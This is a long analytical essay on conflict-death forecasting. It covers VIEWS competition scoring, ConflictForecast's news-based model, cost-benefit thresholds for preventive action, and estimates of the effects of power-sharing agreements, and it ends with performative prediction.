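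Big wars dominate the average because the score measures error in deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a new forecasting model, reports 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, and none in about 60% of countries. A forecast for Ukraine that was 10% too low would add roughly as much error as completely missing a war that killed 5,700 people.

The organisers therefore used two secondary scores. One, a version of the log score, depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the range, such as 26 to 50 deaths, that included the actual toll. The other, the interval score, uses the range that should contain the toll 90% of the time. It is the width of that range plus 20 points for each death by which the toll falls outside it. If the range is 0 to 50 and 60 people die, the score is 50 + 200 = 250. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster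 can't do well by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the toll.

### Who beat the benchmarks

For comparison, the organisers also scored several very simple forecasts. The crudest predicts no deaths anywhere. The best at the country level, Conflictology, treats a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as the 12 equally likely outcomes for every month ahead. If people died in three of those months, it gives a 25% chance of deaths in any coming month. It uses no other information and is modelled on a standard benchmark in meteorology.

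In February 2025, with the test year well under way, PRIO announced that Conflictology was ahead of every entry at both the country and the grid level. At the country level, Randahl and Vegelius's model and a statistical model by Patrick Brandt were close behind. The organisers had added Conflictology only after the contest began, on the advice of the scoring committee, so the teams didn't officially have to beat it. An entry by Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker had used much the same idea from the start.

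Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models, which ranked next after Conflictology in February, finished first of all contributions at the grid level. They don't give the margin for the unseen year or say where Conflictology finished. Hegre and colleagues planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, but PRIO's report on that year lists no such article and refers readers to an online leaderboard. The interim ranking is therefore still the main evidence on country forecasts, and no entry in it had beaten Conflictology.

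The winning grid model first uses a classifier to estimate the chance of any deaths in a cell. A second model, trained only on violent cell-months, then estimates how many people would die if there were violence. The forecast consists of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of violence is 20%, the program draws 200 tolls from the second model and sets the other 800 to zero.

The margins for the earlier test years are public. The table shows how much each forecast reduced the average CRPS. The country column comes from the scores that Hegre and colleagues published, and the grid columns come from those of Mittermaier and colleagues.

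| Year | Countries: Conflictology against "no deaths" | Grid: winning model against "no deaths" | Grid: winning model against the best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 2019 | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| 2020 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2021 | 12% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 3% worse | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 6% | 4% | 4% |

Mittermaier and colleagues asked whether such small gains mean anything. They created artificial data with perfect forecasts, then made a share of the forecasts wrong by swapping violent cell-months with peaceful ones. Each additional 10% swapped worsened the score by 0.018 in data resembling 2018 and by 0.027 in data resembling 2023. By that measure, the model's lead over the best benchmark was equivalent to placing another 8% of violent cell-months correctly in 2018 and another 3% in 2023. Those percentages would be higher if the artificial forecasts also got the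 tolls wrong, as real forecasts do.

The exercise puts the lead in more familiar terms, but the lead could still be luck. The model beat every benchmark in all six years, which is more persuasive, and it had the best average rank in countries that saw violence. When the researchers included peaceful countries, it fell to fifth out of six. It always leaves a small chance of violence, so its score suffers slightly whenever none occurs, though few users would mind that.

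### Where the skill comes from

Most of the forecasts' skill comes from the persistence of violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 with the previous year's deaths. The forecast map looks like a blurred copy of the map of those deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only 7 cells had that many. A rival model predicted 8 such cells. The example was selected for a paper that promotes the rival model, so it illustrates the blurring but doesn't show how common it is.

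Mittermaier and colleagues similarly found that their forecasts were better at locating deaths than at timing them. The predicted risk in a cell stayed fairly steady over the year, while deaths came in bursts. False alarms typically occurred close to active fighting, where the model predicted higher risk across a whole cluster of cells but violence reached only some of them. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model predicted a less than 1% chance of any deaths, but a significant number of people died.

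Bazzi and colleagues tested whether better data would improve forecasts, using unusually detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia. They added hundreds of yearly risk factors to local histories of violence and used several machine-learning methods to forecast violence one year ahead. The models reliably identified places where violence was persistently high but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Bazzi and colleagues concluded that even with data this detailed, the models fell short of a workable early-warning system. Because the data were yearly, the study does not show whether more frequent data would help.

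This agrees with Chadefaux and Schincariol's finding that models using only recent violence can match or beat models with more inputs. The grid results qualify that finding slightly, because the winning model used the full set of inputs and beat the simple benchmarks. But it also used the history of violence more flexibly than the benchmarks did, so its better performance doesn't show that the data on climate, population or the economy helped.

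### Before Tigray and Ukraine

In the first VIEWS competition, researchers had to predict how far monthly conflict deaths would rise or fall between October 2020 and March 2021. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in early November, five weeks after they had submitted their forecasts. Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models scored worse than a forecast of no change anywhere, even though that forecast necessarily missed the escalation in Tigray. Even very sophisticated models, they add, tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

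The later challenge included forecasts for 2022 based on data up to October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fighting in eastern Ukraine was light at the time, and Conflictology's forecast for Ukraine consisted of the death tolls from those months, so it gave no probability to killing on the scale that followed. Conflictology also carried forward a year of heavy fighting in Afghanistan, where the war had largely ended with the Taliban's victory in August 2021. Its average score for 2022 was 124, slightly worse than the 121 for predicting no deaths anywhere. Over the six test years, nine of the ten largest errors of the "no deaths" forecast were in Ethiopia or Ukraine.

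The wars may have been foreseeable despite these failures. The US government publicly warned of an invasion of Ukraine before it began, using intelligence about Russian forces and plans that the challenge's data did not contain. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may reflect missing data, for instance on the motives of the main actors. If so, analysts with such information can add to a forecast, particularly when the model's data show only a quiet year.

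### Newer work on uncertainty

If forecasters can't predict outbreaks, they can still try to state how unsure they are. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible futures guaranteed to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee rests on weaker assumptions than those of most methods, which need their model of conflict to be correct.

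The procedure treats a country's history as a sequence of states, such as peace and war. It attaches a possible future to that history, cuts the combined sequence into segments and reshuffles them. That future stays in the set of predicted futures unless it is more unusual than about 90% of the reshuffled versions.

This method can't distinguish a safe country from one close to collapse if both have always been at peace. If the possible future ends in war, the method has no segments to rearrange and so nothing to compare that future with. The algorithm then draws a random number to decide whether to include the future in the set, and includes it 90% of the time for either country. The guarantee still holds, but the set is no help in telling which country is at risk. Basarkar and colleagues study unbroken histories as a special case because such histories are common in conflict data.

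A guarantee can also hold on average but fail where there is violence. If 99% of cell-months are peaceful, a forecaster who always gives the range "zero to zero" is right 99% of the time and misses every death. Researchers connected with VIEWS have published a method that addresses this by setting a separate guarantee for each size of death toll. Mittermaier and colleagues propose that systems could decline to give a forecast when it would be too uncertain to be useful. They acknowledge that their own ranges are still fairly wide.

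Canada's defence department has asked ten teams to supply machine-generated explanations with their forecasts of conflict deaths, in a contest that PRIO expected to end in 2026. Such explanations could reduce model opacity, but not causal opacity.

### What "accurate" can mean

VIEWS and its competitors can fairly be called accurate about where violence will continue and, in years without a major escalation, roughly how intense it will be. An aid agency can use these forecasts to decide which districts of Somalia will need supplies next year. It should also check how much they add to a map of last year's deaths, which costs almost nothing and is easier to explain.

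Even this accuracy is measured only against the deaths that UCDP records. Its counts depend largely on news reports, and nobody knows exactly how much violence goes unreported. Where journalists can't reach an area, a model trained on these counts may predict peace and score well even if people are being killed there.

For new wars, the most a forecaster can reasonably offer is a well-calibrated small probability, which is hard to check. Suppose a system gives a 2% risk of war to each of 100 country-years, and the risks are independent. If the 2% figure is correct, there is about a 13% chance of no wars. If the true risk is 4%, there is still about a 23% chance of two wars or fewer. A government could therefore watch a hundred such forecasts play out and remain unsure whether the true risk was 2% or 4%.

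## ConflictForecast: deciding when a risk is high enough to act

Whether the difference between a 2% and a 4% risk of war matters depends on what a government could do about it. Mueller and Rauh, the economists behind ConflictForecast, calculated how high the risk must be for action to be worth the cost. That threshold depends on how often the action works, which their forecasts do not measure.

### From news articles to a monthly risk

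The version Mueller and Rauh tested used 4.26 million articles from 1989 to 2020. More than 80% came from a BBC service that translates broadcasts, newspapers and social media from over 150 countries. The rest came from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Economist* and LatinNews. An article counted towards a country if its headline or opening paragraph named the country or its capital.

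A topic model then sorted the words into 30 topics. It was not set up to look for signs of war. One topic included "attack", "kill" and "police", and another included "trade", "agreement" and "export". Mueller and Rauh named these topics "terror" and "trade", but the names had no effect on the forecasts. They kept the number of topics small so that no topic would describe one particular conflict or region.

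The system used each topic's share of a country's monthly coverage and a running total for each topic, in which every month counted for 80% as much as the month after it. Coverage from three months earlier therefore had about half the weight of current coverage. For past violence, the system used only the number of months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500.

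A random forest of 400 decision trees turned these inputs into a probability. Each tree applied up to eight tests to a country, such as whether anyone had died in fighting during the past year or whether the terror topic exceeded a certain share. The results placed the country in a group of similar past cases. The tree's forecast was the fraction of those cases in which violence broke out the next month.

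The trees tended to split on past violence first and on the news later. The same news could therefore affect the forecast differently in a country that had just stopped fighting than in one with a long peace. In countries recovering from war, for instance, growing coverage of trade and finance helped the model detect that the risk was falling.

Mueller and Rauh tested the system one month at a time, from February 2005 to August 2020. For each month, they re-estimated the topics and retrained the forest using only earlier data. This prevented later events from influencing a forecast, even through the way the topics were defined.

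### Forecasting the first deaths

Mueller and Rauh compared forecasts based on the news, on past violence and on both. They calculated the AUC for all possible onsets and then for hard cases alone:

| Inputs | AUC, all cases | AUC, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, adding four million news articles to a model based on three numbers about past violence did not improve its forecasts. In the hard cases, every country had been peaceful for at least ten years, so those three numbers were barely better than guessing. All of the combined model's skill in these cases came from the news. A ministry that chose a system by its overall AUC would see no reason to pay for the articles, although they are what makes the system useful for preventing new conflicts.

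Hard cases are rare, so these results are less certain than the overall ones. The 95% confidence interval for the combined model runs from 0.71 to 0.86. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the news model scored 0.73 in hard cases and the past-violence model scored 0.62, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The news had no advantage when they counted only outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a month. Many countries have some killings before violence reaches that level, and those killings are already a good warning. The news is therefore most valuable for forecasting the first deaths.

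Variables similar to those of the Political Instability Task Force predicted hard cases less well than the news did. In a smaller sample with complete data, they had an AUC of 0.69 in these cases, compared with 0.82 for the news. Adding them to the combined model did not reliably improve it.

News coverage helps predict conflict, but changing the coverage would not prevent it. In the month before a hard onset, the terror topic took up almost twice its usual share of coverage, while topics such as trade and transport shrank. Coverage of peace agreements was also a sign of danger. Mueller and Rauh suggest that this is because countries need such agreements when a severe conflict has just ended and could easily resume.

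### The action threshold

Suppose a government can take some action against a possible conflict, such as sending mediators. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $L$ the loss if the conflict breaks out, and $e$ the share of conflicts that the action prevents. Mueller and Rauh distinguish four outcomes, which have these expected costs:

| | Conflict would break out without action | No conflict would break out |
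|---|---|---|
| **Government acts** | $C + (1-e)L$ (correct warning) | $C$ (false alarm) |
| **Government does not act** | $L$ (missed conflict) | $0$ (correct silence) |

The government pays $C$ whenever it acts, even if no conflict was coming. If one was coming, the action fails in a share $1-e$ of cases, and the country suffers the loss anyway.

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of conflict. The expected cost of doing nothing is $pL$, and the expected cost of acting is $C + p(1-e)L$. Acting is cheaper when

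$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p > \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

If acting costs $1 billion and a conflict costs $100 billion, the cut-off depends on the action's effectiveness like this:

| Share of conflicts prevented ($e$) | Act if the risk is above | False alarms per correct warning at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 4% | 24 |
| 50% | 2% | 49 |

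An action that prevents half of all conflicts is worth taking at any risk above 2%, even though 49 out of 50 warnings at that level will be false. A government that refused to accept false alarms would have to wait until a war was almost certain before acting. If an action prevents less than 1% of conflicts, the cut-off is above 100%, so the action would waste money even when war is certain.

The effectiveness $e$ is a causal effect, so it has to be estimated from research on the causes of conflict, as Mueller and Rauh say. At a forecast risk of 5%, a government should act if its mediators prevent a quarter of conflicts and save its money if they prevent a tenth. The government could not learn which is true from a more accurate forecast.

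Officials who have a forecast but no good estimate of $e$ can turn the rule around and ask how effective the action would have to be:

$$e > \frac{C}{p \times L}$$

At a risk of 5%, the action must prevent more than 20% of conflicts to be worthwhile, and at 2% it must prevent more than half. An official may be able to judge whether the action would prevent that many without knowing exactly how effective it is. With these costs, even an action that always worked would not be worthwhile at the average risk after ten years of peace, which is about 0.2% a month. The forecast risk for a country would have to be several times that average to justify acting.

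The loss $L$ also involves a causal claim. If a country's economy was already failing before the fighting began, preventing the war would not save all the income the country later lost.

### What the rule would have meant from 2005 to 2020

Mueller and Rauh applied their framework to the forecasts from their test. They assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and a conflict $100 billion, and that interventions prevent either 25% or 5% of conflicts. They acknowledge that good estimates of these costs and effects are hard to find. For each level of effectiveness, they looked for the cut-off that would have minimized total cost.

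| | 25% of conflicts prevented | 5% of conflicts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off in the test | 4.7% | about 20% |
| Cut-off according to the formula | 4% | 20% |
| Interventions per month | about 25 | about 10 |
| Saving compared with never intervening | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

The best cut-offs were close to those from the formula, which suggests that the probabilities were fairly well calibrated at those levels. Calibration is essential because the rule uses the probability itself, whereas the AUC depends only on the ranking. Mueller and Rauh also tried AdaBoost, which had a slightly higher AUC in hard cases than the random forest. But most of its probabilities were between 40% and 50%, far above the true frequency of conflict, so a government that applied the rule to them would have intervened almost everywhere.

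With the more effective interventions, conflict would have followed 16% of the warnings, so the government would have spent about $6 billion on six interventions for each conflict that was coming. Since an intervention stops a quarter of those conflicts, that $6 billion would have saved $25 billion on average.

This result depends heavily on the assumed loss of $100 billion. The World Bank estimated that Syria lost $226 billion in GDP in the first six years of its civil war, so $100 billion is a reasonable figure for a major war. But Mueller and Rauh count even one death as an onset, so a single killing can be assigned the same cost as the start of a civil war. If the average loss were $10 billion, the average saving would fall to $2.5 billion for every $6 billion spent. The cut-off would rise from 4% to 40%, and most of the interventions would no longer be worthwhile.

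How well the action works also determines which countries get help. Even with a cut-off of 4.7%, most interventions would have been in countries with recent violence, although hundreds would have been in countries without it. A cut-off of 20% rules out nearly all countries that have long been at peace. The forecasts for hard cases are therefore little use for prevention unless governments have an action that works often enough, or costs little enough, to justify using it when the risk is low. Mueller and Rauh expect prevention to be cheaper in peaceful countries because it is less likely to need soldiers, but their calculation leaves this out.

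Some of the false alarms could still have been useful. Lesotho's risk rose above the cut-off during a political crisis in 2014, when gunmen fired shots in what was described as a coup attempt. UCDP recorded no deaths, so the warning counts as false, but a diplomat would probably have wanted it. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk was above the cut-off long before violence broke out. A score based on the following month counts those early warnings as mistakes, although they would have given a government more time to act. In Belarus, however, the forecast gave no warning before violence broke out in August 2020.

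A successful intervention would also look like a false alarm, because if mediators calmed a crisis, the record would show a high forecast and no deaths. A forecasting system that helped governments prevent wars could therefore appear to become less accurate. Mueller and Rauh assume that neither the forecast nor the prospect of intervention changes the risk, but they acknowledge that published forecasts might change it by affecting what people in the country or abroad expect.

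### Counting later wars

The simple rule treats each month as a separate decision, but wars can last for years and often resume after they end. Mueller (2017) tried to account for this in *How Much Is Prevention Worth?*, a paper for the United Nations and the World Bank. About 57% of civil wars in the data continued into a second year, and each later year of war had a 77% chance of being followed by another. These figures imply an average length of about three and a half years. If every year of war does equal damage, a government that counts only the first year will underestimate the loss, and set its cut-off too high, by a factor of about 3.5. Counting the risk of relapse would lower the cut-off further.

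The countries that Mueller classed as high-risk had an 11% chance of entering armed conflict or civil war within a year. Nearly nine out of ten preventive efforts would therefore have gone to countries that were not about to enter one. Prevention still saved money overall in the simulation, even if it worked only a quarter of the time and cost donors $1 billion a year per country. However, Mueller had fitted the model behind the warnings to the same years, which tends to make forecasts look more accurate than they would have been at the time.

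Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office later paid for a more detailed model, the Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model, and has access to it, according to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*. Ruggieri and Mueller (2022), in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, present it as a benchmark for the ministry's debates about which countries to prioritise and when. They advise the ministry to stay engaged where a conflict has recently calmed down and to rethink its development work in the countries at highest risk. They estimate that stronger prevention would reduce expected costs by $26 billion a month and benefit Britain itself by $630 million a month.

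*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a version of the same model. It divides the path from peace to war into 12 stages, a number the researchers chose by experiment and judgement. A statistical method assigns each country to a stage every month, based mainly on ConflictForecast's estimates of the risk and intensity of violence and on the time since the last conflict. Countries in stages 1 to 4 have very low risk. Those in stages 5 and 6 have a raised risk but little or no violence, those in stages 7 to 10 have mostly had recent violence, and those in stages 11 and 12 are in conflict.

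They then counted how often countries moved from one stage to another between 2000 and 2023. A country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there three months later and a 2% chance of moving to high risk without violence. Countries seldom go straight from a secure peace to war or back, and most pass through the high-risk stages in both directions.

Each stage has an estimated cost. A year in stage 12, for example, is associated with a loss of 9.2% of GDP. The researchers add $900,000 for each death, $100 for each refugee and the cost of emergency aid. Interventions cost $3 per person per year plus an amount that rises with the expected number of deaths. Under their highest cost assumption, acting in a country of Pakistan's size would cost $164 million a quarter in stage 4, perhaps for building institutions, and $9.45 billion in stage 12, where it could require a large peacekeeping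 force.

An intervention makes a country a little more likely to move to a safer stage and a little less likely to move to a more dangerous one. An algorithm then works out when a government should intervene, taking into account that it can decide again in every later period. Future gains and losses count for less, at a discount rate of 4%. The model gives these average returns for countries outside the richest quarter:

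| Situation | Return on each dollar spent |
|---|---|
| No recent violence | $26 to $75 |
| High risk after recent violence | up to $103 |
| High violence | $27 |

Earlier work for the World Bank had put the average return at $16. The new figures are higher mainly because the model includes the lasting damage from the conflict trap. Returns are lower during a war than in the high-risk stages because interventions are much more expensive. Mueller and colleagues point out that 77% of the high-risk countries are missing from the World Bank's list of fragile and conflict-affected states, which the IMF also uses. The two institutions could therefore overlook the countries where estimated returns are highest.

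### What the returns assume

An intervention in the model could be any policy that makes war less likely, and the researchers assume how well it works. A finance minister who accepted the return of $75 on each dollar would therefore still not know which policy to fund.

Mueller and colleagues tested three sets of assumptions:

| Scenario | Effectiveness | Extra intervention cost per expected death |
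|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2% | $200,000 |
| Neutral | 5% | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | 10% | $10,000 |

The main text uses a policy that is 10% effective as its example, but the returns in the table above come from the neutral scenario, which assumes 5%, so they are more cautious than a reader of the main text might think. The researchers also call 10% conservative, citing a separate estimate that power-sharing agreements can reduce violence by close to 50%. That estimate covers only one kind of agreement, however, and governments can't secure such an agreement for $3 per person wherever a forecast is high.

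The researchers offer more direct evidence from government budgets. In their model, a policy with 10% effectiveness reduces violence by 7% to 10%. For comparison, they looked at countries whose budget balance had improved by at least 1.5% of GDP more than the IMF had forecast. Conflict deaths in these countries were about 9% lower than in countries that had faced a similar risk of violence without such an improvement. The similarity is encouraging, but the researchers warn that cause and effect are difficult to establish. Unexpected good fortune, such as a better harvest, may improve a country's budget and also reduce violence in other ways.

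Even if the effect is real, achieving it may cost far more than the model assumes. The researchers calculate that achieving the same budget improvement through grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, compared with the model's $3. If the benefits stayed the same, a return of $75 would fall to about $22 at Chad's cost and about $2 at Libya's. Prevention would still pay for itself, as the researchers argue, and the grants would have other benefits, but a return of $2 leaves much less room for error.

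How a government improves its budget also matters. Unexpected spending cuts of at least 1.1% of GDP were associated with about 8.5% more deaths. If that association is causal, cutting spending to improve the budget could make war more likely. In the simple rule, $e$ would then be negative, and no level of risk would justify the cuts.

The returns depend most on the damage that war does to the economy. When the model includes lost GDP, the researchers say, policies always appear cost-effective. A calculation that always favours action can help a government decide where to act first, but not whether to act at all. Without lost GDP, returns are much lower, and in the pessimistic scenario interventions pay only in stages 6, 8, 9 and 10. They no longer pay in stage 5, where countries have been peaceful for years but are at some risk.

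The case for acting before violence starts therefore depends a good deal on how much of the lost GDP war caused. The researchers estimated the losses by comparing each country's growth in different stages, after adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. They accept that economic trouble may also cause conflict, and that something else may cause both. In either case, preventing the conflict would save less than the model assumes.

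### The option of acting later

A government that ignores a warning can still try to stop the fighting after it starts. *If You Only Have a Hammer*, a companion paper by the team behind the dynamic model (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), studies this choice between acting early and waiting. It estimates that using a forecast is worth more than 60% of GDP, partly because a government without one can't tell which peaceful countries are in danger. But a forecast would have no value for prevention if no action reduced the risk of war, so the estimate depends on having actions that do.

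The paper also finds that being able to de-escalate wars weakens the incentive to prevent them. Under the simple rule, if a war would cost a government $100 billion and prevention costs $1 billion and is 10% effective, the government should act at any risk above 10%. If it can also spend $10 billion on peacekeepers who will avert half the damage once a war has begun, a war costs it $60 billion in all, and the cut-off for prevention rises to about 17%. Prevention, however, strengthens the incentive to de-escalate, because ending a war is worth more if the government will also work to keep it from starting again.

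The right response to a forecast can therefore differ between governments, even if they agree on the risk and on the damage a war would do. At a 12% risk, a government without peacekeepers should try to prevent the war, while one with effective peacekeepers would do better to wait.

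## Power-sharing agreements: using forecasts to measure whether prevention works

To decide whether a risk is high enough to justify acting, a government has to know how often its action works. A forecast doesn't contain that information, but researchers can use forecasts to get it. *Building bridges to peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2024) does this for power-sharing agreements, in which opponents in a conflict agree to divide political, territorial, economic or military power. It compares countries that signed an agreement with countries that had a similar forecast risk but didn't sign one. This comparison doesn't require knowing why a country was in danger, so a causally opaque forecast can help identify a lever, something a decision maker can change to affect the outcome.

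Acting on forecasts also makes them harder to judge, because once governments respond to warnings, the record of violence reflects their responses as well as the original danger.

### Comparing countries at similar risk

Negotiators seek power-sharing agreements where people are already killing each other. A country with a middling forecast has almost no chance of signing one in the next three months, compared with about 6% for the countries where the forecasts predict the most intense violence. Almost 90% of agreements do not completely stop the violence, but Mueller and Rauh point out that blaming the agreements for the violence that follows is like blaming a medical treatment for the poor health of the people who need it.

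Comparing each country before and after its agreement can make agreements look more effective than they are. Agreements often follow a surge in killing, and some surges subside without an agreement.

Mueller and Rauh began with 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020. They used the ConflictForecast method to produce monthly forecasts for 2000 to 2020, each looking 12 months ahead and using only information available at the time. They selected agreements with no other agreement in the 6, 12 or 18 months before or after, so that the effects of different agreements wouldn't mix. They then drew random dates from periods without agreements, chosen so that the forecasts for the preceding months had the same distribution as those before the real agreements. The forecasts used for this matching were based only on past violence.

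Finally, they compared how violence changed in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose violence occurs in 80% of months before an agreement and 60% afterwards, while in the comparison group it falls from 80% to 74%. The estimated effect of the agreement is then a reduction of 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points.

### What the agreements achieved

Mueller and Rauh (2023) reported the following average effects when they presented the study to the journal's panel. The falls in deaths are approximate because the original estimates are in logarithms.

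| Agreements | Months before and after | Cases | Fall in share of months with violence | Fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 135 | 2 points | 13% |
| All | 12 | 71 | 9 points | 29% |
| All | 18 | 47 | 12 points | 35% |
| Comprehensive | 6 | 59 | 7 points | 33% |
| Comprehensive | 12 | 47 | 14 points | 52% |
| Comprehensive | 18 | 44 | 14 points | 59% |

A comprehensive agreement tries to settle all the main issues in a conflict. The 73 in the data are much more likely than other agreements to cover matters such as human rights and court reform. Their estimated effects over 12 and 18 months are statistically significant at the 1% level, whereas none of the estimates for all agreements together is significant even at the 5% level. The estimated 14-point fall over 12 months is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 24 points.

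It is less certain that comprehensive agreements work better than others. The 12-month estimates differ by about 6 points, but each has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Opponents who settled every major issue may also have been closer to peace before they signed.

The effects grew over time. A year after a comprehensive agreement, violence was about 20 points less frequent than the comparison implied, and deaths were about 60% lower. *Power-sharing agreements*, the summary by the journal Economic Policy, gives these figures for power-sharing agreements in general, not only comprehensive ones. A mediator who relied on it would expect more than twice the average effect the study found for all agreements over 12 months.

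The estimates also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier discussion paper, Mueller and Rauh estimated that an agreement reduced the occurrence of violence by 8% and its intensity by 18% on average. Violence falls after agreements in every version, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The averages also include failures. Iraq's first power-sharing agreement after the American-led invasion preceded a dramatic escalation. Sunni tribes outside the deal launched an insurgency, and some of the insurgents later formed Islamic State.

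### What else could explain the fall

These estimates are causal only if violence in the countries that signed would have followed the same path as in the comparison group without an agreement. Matching on forecast risk makes this more plausible, but it can't remove differences that the forecasts miss.

Suppose that 200 conflicts have identical histories, with violence in 80% of months. In half of them, both sides are secretly exhausted, and violence will fall to 50% of months whether or not they sign an agreement. In the other half, it will stay at 80%. Agreements have no effect, but the two sides sign one in 80 of the 100 exhausted conflicts and in 20 of the others. Violence then occurs in 56% of months after an agreement and 74% of months in the comparison group. Under this method, the estimated effect of agreements would be an 18-point reduction in violence, which is larger than any of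 the average effects in the table.

Mueller and Rauh warn that they will underestimate the effect of agreements if their forecasts miss part of the danger. That is right if diplomats push for agreements where they privately expect the worst violence. But if the forecasts miss a readiness for peace, Mueller and Rauh will overestimate the effect.

They tested for hidden differences in several ways. Violence did not clearly diverge between the two groups before the agreements. They also examined forecasts based on both news coverage and past violence. As an agreement approached, these forecasts began to overpredict the occurrence of violence by around 10 points, so the coverage had not indicated that violence was about to fall. This is evidence against a publicly visible move towards peace, but the model would have overpredicted violence just as much if the warring parties had been secretly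 exhausted as if the agreement had been effective.

Other policies may account for part of the effect. Peacekeeping increased sharply after comprehensive agreements, but adjusting for troops or budgets left the estimated effect at about 15 points. Mueller and Rauh accept that their estimate also includes the effects of the mediation, aid and security support that accompany agreements.

A study by Mueller and Dominic Rohner, described on VoxEU, comes closer to an experiment. It examined Northern Ireland's 26 district councils from 1973 to 2001, including districts where the political balance was so close that chance could affect who gained power. Power-sharing reduced violence there too. Exhaustion is a less likely explanation when chance helps decide who shares power, but a district council is very different from a national government after a civil war.

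Even if the estimates are causal, an outside government can send mediators but can't guarantee an agreement. If mediators succeed in one case out of five and an agreement reduces the frequency of violence by 14 points, sending mediators reduces it by less than 3 points on average. The study also provides little evidence about preventing a first war, because countries at low risk almost never sign these agreements.

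### Budgets and IMF programmes

The budget and spending results in the IMF paper come from the same method, which Mueller and colleagues also applied to unemployment and to the IMF's own programmes. They measured unexpected policy changes by comparing successive editions of the IMF's economic forecasts, and matched countries on the predicted intensity of conflict.

| Event | Estimated change in violence |
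|---|---|
| Budget balance improves by at least 1.5% of GDP more than forecast | 9% fewer deaths |
| Public spending is at least 1.1% of GDP lower than forecast | 8.5% more deaths; violence in 2 points more of the months |
| Unemployment is at least 0.81 points lower than forecast | 5.2% fewer deaths; violence 1.1 points less likely |
| IMF approves a programme or a programme review | Violence 1.5 points less likely on average, about 4 points after a year |

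The budget result passed one important check, since violence in the two groups did not differ significantly before the improvement. But a war that is winding down can also improve a budget, because trade resumes and more people pay taxes. If the IMF raises its forecast for that reason, the method wrongly counts the peace as an effect of the better budget. The estimate for deaths after a fall in unemployment is weaker still, because the two groups were already following different trends.

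IMF programmes provide loans in return for economic policies agreed with the government. The estimate includes approvals of programme reviews as well as new programmes. A government usually has to carry out much of what it promised before the IMF approves a review, so the countries with approved reviews may already be better governed, which wouldn't necessarily show in their past violence. Mueller and colleagues also say that their method doesn't separate the IMF's contribution from the work of other lenders, donors and UN agencies. The result is better evidence that IMF programmes don't usually provoke violence, as some critics fear they do, than that they prevent it.

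### When protection hides the danger

Successful prevention makes correct warnings look like false alarms, which can also distort the next version of a model. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% risk of conflict for each of 100 countries, and governments then prevent half of the conflicts, so about 10 break out instead of 20. If developers retrain the model on the new data, it will forecast a 10% risk for similar countries. A government that acts only above 15% would then stop helping them, and the risk would return to 20%.

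Past protection can have the same effect on a new model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that American hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Rules learned from the data rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If doctors had used the forecast to send these patients home, they would have removed the protection that made the forecast correct.

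The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they couldn't tell what similar errors it might contain. For instance, pregnant women might have survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could see and change the weight.

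Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using data on 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and proposed investigating before changing the model. Reading the model helped them find suspicious patterns, but explaining those patterns took medical knowledge. An expert who changes asthma's weight from negative to positive still has to estimate how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care.

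The same thing could happen with peacekeepers. If the peacekeepers in the earlier example of 100 crises had cut every risk by nine-tenths instead of a third, war would have followed about 5% of crises with a mission and 19% of those without one. A model trained on those data could forecast a lower risk of war wherever there was a mission. Its forecasts would be correct until someone used them to decide which missions to close, because closing a mission would raise the risk.

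### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A traffic app that reports a clear road can fill it with cars, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their review of this research. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. For example, a forecast of war could provoke one side to strike first.

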